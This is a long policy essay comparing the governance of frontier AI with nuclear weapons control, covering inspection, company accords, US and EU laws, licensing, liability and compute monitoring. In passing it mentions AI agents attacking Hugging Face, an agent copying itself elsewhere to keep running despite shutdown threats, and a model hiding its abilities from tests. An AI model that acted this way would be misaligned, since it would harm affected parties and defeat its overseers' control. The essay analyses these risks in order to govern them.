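A lesson from nuclear history applies to AI only if its cause is present in both cases. After Louis Slotin's fatal accident, Los Alamos stopped letting people do criticality experiments by hand, because a chain reaction grows faster than anyone can react. A language model has almost nothing in common with a plutonium core, but a fast AI agent could also finish an attack before anyone read an alert. It therefore makes sense to rely on a barrier that doesn't depend on human reaction time.

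The electronic locks on nuclear weapons are a harder case. Klyman and Piliero say that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and they quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wants an equivalent for AI that countries would be glad for their competitors to use. Sharing locks made sense because a lock prevents unauthorised use without making the bomb more destructive. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from military power. For example, a method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful to an army. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding, which found that more complex nuclear safety technology required each side to reveal more about its own systems and to have more trust in the other. Matheny's idea is most promising for simple tools that reveal little and add no military power.

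Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, examined 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing a technology in its early years, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation for AI. She accepts the usual differences between AI and nuclear weapons but argues that the comparison is still useful, because writers use it for more than copying institutions. They also use it to find concepts for analysing rivalry, to learn what has failed, and to make bold proposals easier to discuss. For example, international control of computing power sounds less absurd given that Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to share control of the bomb.

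Her conclusion is reasonable but modest, because being able to discuss a proposal is little evidence that it would work. Warnings need the same test as recommendations, since a plan that failed in 1946 might succeed if the causes of its failure were absent. Her method may also have favoured the comparison. She included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, and a writer who found the comparison unhelpful would have had little reason to write one.

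Even so, most writers in her sample who discussed an atomic-style agency for AI stressed its limits. Scholars also tended to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons. They were most optimistic about domestic safety rules, which fits the test because reactor regulators and AI regulators both have to judge whether a company has controlled a complex and dangerous system.

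### The differences one by one

The main differences do not all make AI harder to control.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument or agent | A bomb has no aims | Agents choose their own steps | Mostly harder |
| What inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Chips, but not copies of a finished model | Feasible for training, very hard after a leak |
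| Owner | Governments | Mostly private companies | Mixed |
| Range of uses | Weapons, electricity, medicine and research | Almost every kind of work | Harder |
| Visibility | Tests leave radioactive traces | No agreed sign of a decisive advance | Harder |
| Length of the lead | Four years, from 1945 to 1949 | About half a year over open-weight models | Less time, but less temptation to exploit a monopoly |
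| Pace of change | Seven years from the first atomic bomb to the first hydrogen bomb | New models every few months | Harder |

The comparison works best for materials that can be counted. Klyman and Piliero, who criticize the comparison, agree that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs. Bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and frontier models need advanced chips. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of these chips. The 1946 consultants' reason for controlling uranium therefore also applies to the chips used to train frontier models.

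The comparison stops applying when training ends, because a thief can copy a model without removing the original, whereas stealing plutonium leaves less of it in the store. According to one study Hatz cites, inspectors could verify an AI agreement about as well as a nuclear one if they concentrated on chips. According to another, chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. A thief would still need many chips to run thousands of agents, so a stolen model is more dangerous in the hands of a government or a large company than in those of someone with a few computers.

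### Who owns the technology

An article in Mint calls the development of AI and of the bomb "polar opposites", because the US government started and supervised the bomb project and understood the science. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Ivo Daalder, in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, sees a double standard. Amodei compares the most powerful AI to nuclear material that someone could turn into weapons, yet his company may legally build and sell it. Daalder's argument applies to anyone who makes that comparison and opposes regulation, but Amodei has asked for regulation.

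Gibbons compares an American president, who can launch nuclear weapons on his own authority, with the head of an AI company, who can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person, but she finds the company's position worse. Voters choose a president, Congress can impeach one, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company heads answer mainly to investors.

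Her argument is sound on who has the right to decide, but weaker on how strong the checks are. Impeachment takes weeks, which is too slow to stop missiles that arrive in about half an hour. A government can overrule a company after it releases a model, as the Commerce Department did when its export controls led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, but it can't do this once people have downloaded the model.

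Private ownership also weakens what American nuclear officials call surety, which means keeping every weapon safe, guarded and under authorised control. But an AI company earns money by giving as many people as possible access to its models. Gibbons argues that if these models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they need the same standard of protection. Very few of today's products would meet it, so a company that sells a model widely is either treating it as far less dangerous than a bomb or relying heavily on its guardrails.

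Outsiders learn more about privately built AI than they did about the atomic bomb. Coxon could leave Anthropic and tell the public what he feared, while the secrecy rules of 1946 restricted such warnings much more. OpenAI published an account of its own worst failure within weeks. A government that took over the AI companies to control them might end this openness.

### Many uses and few signs

Klyman and Piliero think nuclear technology was easier to control because a country can produce electricity without the two processes that yield bomb material, enriching uranium to a high level and extracting plutonium from used fuel. They see no such separation between peaceful and dangerous uses of AI. A system that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

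The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is less clear than is sometimes claimed. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants rejected inspection alone because peaceful and military plants overlapped so much, and France extracts plutonium, which can be used in weapons, to make fuel for its power stations. Inspectors can still measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but nobody has a similar measurement that separates harmless from harmful AI.

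AI's range of uses also means that governments would give up more by limiting it. Kluth notes that the main peaceful benefit of nuclear technology was electricity, whereas superintelligence might help to cure diseases. Governments would therefore need to be more certain of the danger before they limited AI. But a bargain that offered safe access to AI in return for accepting limits would also be more attractive than the nuclear version, which offered help with reactors.

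Rivals may not be able to tell when one of them has built a superintelligence. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, according to the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. No similar sampling would detect the first superintelligence, and even its makers might take time to recognise it. *towards mutually assured cooperation*, a post on an online forum, argues that this uncertainty could lead a frightened government to attack before a rival gained a decisive lead. Such an attack could happen even if no one ever built a superintelligence.

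### A short lead and a fast pace

The United States has a large lead in computing power. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Foreign Affairs that American firms control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%. But American models are only months ahead of Chinese open-weight models.

A short lead could make AI development more dangerous, but it might also make a fair agreement easier. Hatz cites a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. In that model, safety work can even raise the risk by encouraging a developer to release a less mature system sooner. A short lead also leaves little room for Bertrand Russell's idea of using a monopoly to force an agreement. The case for an easier agreement comes from Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also cites. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected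 the Baruch Plan because it seemed to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable. By that reasoning, an American proposal to freeze everyone's computing power at its present level would meet the same suspicion, because the United States would keep its 70% share.

Slow negotiations are risky because AI advances quickly. The UN commission discussed the Baruch Plan and rival proposals for about three years. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it will grow roughly 500-fold in three years (nine doublings, or 2⁹ = 512). The rate may slow, but an agreement about the models that existed when talks began would probably be out of date before anyone signed it. Negotiators would do better to agree on rules that tighten as capability grows than to list particular systems.

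Some critics conclude that governments should not model AI governance on nuclear weapons policy. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that nuclear ideas raise expectations too high and distract from practical rules for particular sectors. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* treats advanced AI as an information technology and recommends learning from how states handled earlier ones. Klyman and Piliero favour rules about conduct, like the agreement that limits how American and Soviet warships behave near each other, because such rules can last while the technology changes. These suggestions suit misuse well but do less about loss of control, because an AI that has escaped its operators, unlike a navy captain, does not take orders from the government that signed the agreement.

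### A bomb has no aims of its own

Some people think the nuclear comparison understates the danger of AI. A stored bomb does nothing to defeat its safeguards, so its guards have to worry only about other people. According to the Modern War Institute, nuclear security requires controlling people through locks, treaties and chains of command, while AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

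Deterrence has the same limitation. If it kept the peace during the Cold War, it did so because leaders in Washington and Moscow wanted to live. Kluth observes that AI does not necessarily share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe, and he asks what happens to Cold War strategy when the models act on their own. A threat to destroy a data centre might deter the company that owns it but not an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere. If the agent were trying to keep running, the threat could even encourage it to spread.

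Kluth thinks the usual Cold War picture may be too optimistic even for the human players. Strategists often described the superpowers with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. Suppose two AI companies get 3 points each if both slow down and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, racing is always better. Over many rounds, each can slow down for as long as the other does and race forever after a betrayal. If the chance of another round is *d*, cooperation is worthwhile when:

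3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

This is true when *d* is at least one half. The superpowers had good reason to expect many more rounds. If AI companies believe that the next breakthrough will probably decide the contest for good, *d* falls below one half and cooperation collapses, even if the companies' goals stay the same. Talk of a final winner can therefore make a race worse, even if no company ever wins for good. An agreement that punished cheating immediately would help, because it would reduce the 5 points a company could gain by racing alone.

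The difference between a bomb and an agent occasionally makes control easier, because an agent, unlike a bomb, can refuse a wrongful order. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident refused to take part. If alignment worked reliably, a powerful AI would be safer than a bomb in this respect. The difference hardly matters for misuse, because a criminal who uses an obedient model to write malware is using it as an instrument.

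### Whether nuclear control succeeded

Every comparison so far rests on the assumption that the world managed nuclear weapons well enough to learn from. The usual evidence is that only nine countries have them and that nobody has used one in war for 81 years. The Foreign Affairs essay disputes how much credit the system of control deserves for this.

It points out that many countries gave up the bomb for other reasons. South Korea and Taiwan yielded to American pressure, backed by promises of protection and threats to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland found their programmes too expensive. Argentina and Brazil abandoned theirs after becoming democracies, and Israeli air strikes ended the programmes in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and succeeded in building it.

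Some but not all of these causes exist for AI. The United States can offer allies access to chips and models, as it once offered protection, so pressure on friendly governments might work again. Expense is likely to restrain fewer countries as the cost of AI falls, which Klyman and Piliero list among the features that set AI apart from nuclear weapons.

The years without nuclear war are even harder to interpret, because several crises ended well partly by luck. During the Cuban crisis, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In the same crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes how, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles at its highest level of confidence. Protocol required the officer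 on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report it up the chain of command at once, but he correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

If the yearly chance of nuclear war was a constant *p*, the chance of 81 years without one was (1 − *p*)^81. That is 92% if *p* was 0.1%, 44% if it was 1% and 19% if it was 2%. The 81-year record is therefore quite compatible with a yearly risk of 1%, which would add up to a 63% chance of nuclear war over a century. It is strong evidence only against much higher yearly risks. The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to do the calculation after a war that killed everyone.

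Browne, the former defence secretary, concludes that the world has been lucky and cannot expect the same luck with AI beyond its control. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the Foreign Affairs essay, also warns in its headline that luck can run out. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* adds that the Baruch Plan offered an alternative to these close calls. The near-misses show that living with large arsenals was riskier than it looked, but they do not show that the Baruch Plan was achievable, and Zaidi and Dafoe give strong reasons to think it was not. The gains that countries did make are not secure either. Daryl Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, Russia and China are all upgrading their arsenals and that a more dangerous era lies ahead without new restraints.

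If nuclear control owed much to luck, the fact that people managed the bomb doesn't show that they will manage AI. Individual measures can still be worth copying where people know why they worked. Keeping the core out of a bomb prevented a nuclear explosion when an aircraft crashed, and this did not depend on luck. Petrov's case supports giving people time to doubt an alarm or an order. Kluth wants AI to go no faster than human speed for that reason, but a person who must review the work of 1,200 agents may not have time to doubt anything.

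*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. The events of 1946 partly support this. Congress did not need Stalin's consent to pass the Atomic Energy Act, which still governed the American industry after the UN talks had failed. But in 1946 the government already owned the plants, the material and the bombs. Today Congress would be dealing with companies that own the technology, sell it around the world and can afford to fight the rules.

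## National rules to replace or back up company promises

A government that doubts company guardrails has options ranging from endorsing the companies' own promises to taking over their laboratories. To see how these options differ, suppose a company wants to train a model much more capable than any before it. Its staff have found no sign of danger, but they cannot show that people could control the model during training or once it starts doing research inside the company. At the end of 2026, no federal law written for AI lets anyone outside the company forbid the training.

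### Slowing down by agreement

Many of the people who would train such a model want a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, workers at the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives signed it too. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but it did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, but said only that the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

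Amodei wanted to start sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show how a capable agent goes wrong. Researchers can now study deception and hacking in real systems, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

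The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement at once, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

But a bank supervisor works for a public authority that can order the bank to change, while an embedded evaluator has only a contract with the company. If the company had no convincing argument that its model was safe, evaluators could report this and perhaps publish it, but they could not stop the training. They also need the company's goodwill to get access again. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies have withheld the full access they promised partly to protect intellectual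 property. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research partly addresses evaluators' dependence on the company, because it protects unfavourable findings. Evaluators would be more independent if a public body chose them and paid them from a charge on all the companies.

The planned standards body has a similar weakness, since it would lack federal oversight and a company could leave after an unwelcome ruling. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, it can expel them from the business, and a government agency approves its rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the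 three companies first wanted federal oversight for their body too. They have since decided to go ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to receive the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and sets up no common government-appointed auditor. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). However, the accord also states that "it may make sense to codify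 these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

Under the accord, the directors' committee is the body most likely to refuse the training run. The auditor would give the committee limited help, because auditors under the accord check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and a monitor can work as intended but still be too weak for the next model.

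### What the nuclear operators did

Peer inspection has worked well in one dangerous industry, nuclear power. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. By the end of 1979 the American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants.

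The institute sends teams to plants, including experienced staff from other plants. They watch the operators at work for about two weeks, report what they find and rate the plant. The institute also collects reports of faults from every plant and tells the others what to change. A typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one a year by 1990. New government rules also contributed to this improvement.

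The political scientist Joseph Rees explained the institute's influence in his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, every utility believed that another serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry. The institute announced ratings to the chief executives in front of their peers, and a poor rating could raise a plant's insurance premiums. The utilities mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by teaching one another.

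They also had a regulator behind them. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked better after the regulator had stepped in. The institute had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to change enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a damning report, and the company's top executives left.

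AI companies share some of the utilities' fear, because one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers and guard the methods that inspectors would need to see. Nuclear inspectors knew what good operation looked like, whereas nobody has yet safely run a model much more capable than today's. An AI institute could spread lessons about monitoring and test environments quickly, and might have prevented one contractor's mistake from recurring at a second company. But it would not reliably stop a company that badly wanted to train its next model.

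### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Illinois has a related law, SB 315.

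These laws make some company promises enforceable. If a company's framework said it would never train a model without a convincing safety case, California could fine it for breaking that promise. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy, so a company's legally binding promises aren't necessarily its strictest.

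The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. One way to comply is to follow a code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to withdraw it from the European market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the company is the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable, and the Act gives no clear power to stop a training run in California for a model not yet on sale in Europe.

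The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out duties that grow with a company's size. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

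A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead require the most powerful models to go through a Department of Energy testing programme before going on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

| Rule | Status | Who checks | Power to stop a release | Power to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | State emergency office and attorney general | None, only fines | None |
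| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | A state office for AI and the attorney general | None, only fines | None |
| EU AI Act | In force for frontier models | European Commission's AI Office | Yes, within the EU | No clear power |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | Department of Energy | Yes, if the developer skips testing | Its focus is release |

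The FRONTIER Act's requirement that a catastrophic risk be "imminent" could make it hard to stop a company from training a model that nobody understands well. The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. Suppose officials thought a training run had a 5% chance of ending in disaster, because nobody understood the model well enough to lower the figure. The secretary has to justify an order at a hearing, and officials would have good reason to worry but little evidence to show a judge, so the company would probably be free to train the model. Any order would also be temporary, since the first lasts 45 days and a final one lasts 90 days unless the secretary makes a fresh finding.

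These limits protect companies from arbitrary officials. They also partly address a complaint by Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off (reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could overrule the secretary, and Congress would receive every order. The drawback is that the limits favour the company when little is known about its model.

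The verifiers face the same suspicion as embedded evaluators because the developer hires them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes the arrangement because verifiers can update their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite technical standards. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, expects competition among verifiers to improve their work. But competition can also make their work worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave high ratings to many investments that later failed. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be licensed and the government to report annually on their independence. Having the regulator assign verifiers to companies would be a stronger protection.

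### A speed limit and a licence

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), asking for stronger powers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists its five principles. Companies would assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Every frontier company would let evaluators work inside it. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable model to help improve its successors. Regulators could stop models that reached a given level of capability without meeting the matching safety standard.

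Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If the research for the first model takes 120 days and each model halves the time needed for the next, ten generations would take about 240 days. If the company had to wait 75 days before using each model to build the next, they would take about 915 days, and people would have time to study each model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would allow up to 26 generations a year, compared with four under a 90-day wait.

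The waiting period limits how often models improve one another but not how large each improvement is. Companies could keep using older models during the wait. Amodei exempts safety work, so someone would have to decide whether research counts as safety work when it can also make agents more useful.

His last principle comes close to a licence, which would move the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. A drug company already has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before it can sell it. With a licence for frontier training, an AI company would submit its safety case, and the regulator could refuse the licence because the evidence was incomplete. Officials who put the chance of disaster at 5% would have ample grounds to refuse. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, as in aviation and medicine,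 but that he gives no values for the capability thresholds.

Setting the standard is the hardest part of licensing, because demanding proof of safety would in effect ban frontier training and accepting any well-written document would change nothing. A workable licence could come in stages. The regulator might allow a tenth of the planned computing, require tests of the partly trained model, and allow the rest only if the results matched the company's predictions. The tests would show if the company had misjudged how fast dangerous abilities were growing. They would miss a model that recognised them and hid its abilities, so the regulator would also need evidence about the network's internal workings and the containment around it.

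Anthropic is now imposing something like a licensing requirement on itself. Amodei says the company will extend its six-week delay in training its next model if security and alignment are not good enough by January. Evidence about security and alignment is the right kind to use, but Anthropic decides whether it is sufficient and also earns money from the model. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

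### Making companies pay

Strict liability would leave the decision with the company but make it pay for any harm it caused, however careful it had been. American courts already apply this rule to some very dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A victim suing for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when nobody has established what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Amodei prefers to keep fault-based liability, though he insists that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

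Liability works well for harm that a company can afford to pay for, but badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion believes its next model has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it would train the model if it expected to earn $30 billion from it. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no court left to make the company pay.

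Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial remedy in 2024. When a small accident reveals the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, courts could add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. If a breach like the one at Hugging Face showed a one-in-10,000 chance of a $50 trillion disaster, the company would owe $5 billion even if the breach itself had cost little. Courts would have to estimate that chance, and experts disagree about it enormously. Compulsory insurance would be another way to get the decision made earlier, because an insurer could refuse to cover the training run, though it would want the same evidence as a regulator.

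Courts can occasionally stop an activity before it causes harm. Plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt AI development, according to a headline in the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. To win, they would have to convince a judge of dangers that AI researchers still disagree about.

### State ownership

A government that owned the frontier laboratories could block any training run without persuading a company or a court. The United States put atomic energy under government ownership in 1946, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Department of Energy include nationalisation among its options for managing superintelligence. Nationalisation would remove the commercial pressure to release a model early, and would make theft easier to prevent if the government moved the work to guarded sites.

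Under state ownership, military and political pressure might replace commercial pressure. In October 1957 a reactor that the British state owned and ran at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, caught fire and spread radioactive material over the surrounding country. Engineers had altered the fuel to meet the demand for hydrogen bomb materials, which reduced the margin of safety. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. An official who wanted to get the most powerful AI before China did would be a poor judge of whether the next model was safe. State ownership would therefore need an independent regulator as much as private ownership does, and secrecy could make it harder for the public to check the regulator's work.

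### Incumbents, lost benefits and China

Large companies often benefit from regulation because they can afford to comply. Le Pogam thinks that regulating frontier companies would let the incumbents write the rules and keep others out. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere made a similar complaint about the planned standards body, using the word "cartel". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

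The objection is strong against a standards body run by the leading companies but much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because a company with less than $5 billion in revenue would never need a verifier. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsors say it covers only a handful of companies and spares start-ups. Delaying the leading companies would, if anything, help smaller rivals catch up.

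Delay could also postpone life-saving treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. Suppose more advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year. A three-month delay would then lead to 2.5 million more deaths, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed a billion people by more than 0.25 percentage points. People who put the risk at several per cent will find that easy to accept, unlike those who think it negligible. The delay would probably lead to fewer deaths than this, because hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models.

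The Trump administration's main argument is that slowing down would let China take the lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares part of the concern, which is one reason he opposes a pause. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every 75-day wait stopped American progress completely and Chinese companies never slowed, that lead would disappear after three to five generations of models.

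The actual loss would be smaller because American researchers would keep working during each wait, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to copy. Amodei would also protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and China's remote access to data centres. The administration's argument is strongest against a long halt by the United States alone, but it is weak for the undemonstrated model, because a country gains no advantage over China from a system it can't control. The administration also showed, by imposing export controls on Claude Fable 5, that it will intervene when it sees a danger, though it acted after the release and used a law that Congress had not written for that purpose.

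Members of Congress also disagree about whether federal law should override state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding state law a "non-starter" in June, when the House was considering an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control. A stricter bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

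## International control, deterrence and a ban

A US law can stop a training run in California but not one in Beijing or Abu Dhabi. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they explain why many people who want firm limits on AI want them to be international.

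Proposals for international control include an agency that inspects data centres, a laboratory that countries own together, a treaty that prohibits superintelligence, and threats to sabotage any country's attempt to build it. All of these require governments to know roughly what is happening in other countries' data centres.

### An inspection agency

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes an agency of this kind in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Organisations with large numbers of chips would report how much computation they used for AI to their own government and the agency. Later, the chips would send these reports automatically. The agency and its members would agree on limits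 on computation, which each member would write into its own law. Members would get technical help in managing their AI systems, and countries outside the agreement could not buy the best chips.

This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Aguirre's agency would have more power than the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks what countries do with their uranium but cannot limit how much they enrich. Aguirre's agency could set a limit for AI and lower it as AI methods improved.

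Altman has often cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for overseeing AI. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) concluded that a nuclear-style governance structure may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. This description fits the training of a frontier model but not a finished model that anyone can download.

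The main objection is that AI is already too widespread. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), tens of firms and countries develop it, which makes its spread much harder to reduce than the spread of nuclear weapons. But only a few of those firms can afford the largest training runs, so an agency could monitor only those runs. How long that would be enough depends on how quickly training costs fall.

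### What inspectors can learn from chips

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The time a training run takes is:

total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second from each chip)

If training a model takes 5×10²⁶ FLOP and each chip delivers 4×10¹⁴ FLOP a second, 100,000 chips would finish in about 145 days. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 chips at about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost about $3 billion. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the site would need 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A government would struggle to hide such a site from satellites, chip suppliers and foreign intelligence agencies. It could hide 1,000 chips in an ordinary building, but they would take about 40 years to train the model.

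This protection weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, reaching the same level after three years would take 1/27 of the compute.

| Chips | Time to train the model today | After three years of better methods | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | about 5 days | about 5 hours |
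| 1,000 | 40 years | about 18 months | about 20 days |
| 16 | about 2,500 years | about 92 years | about 3.4 years |

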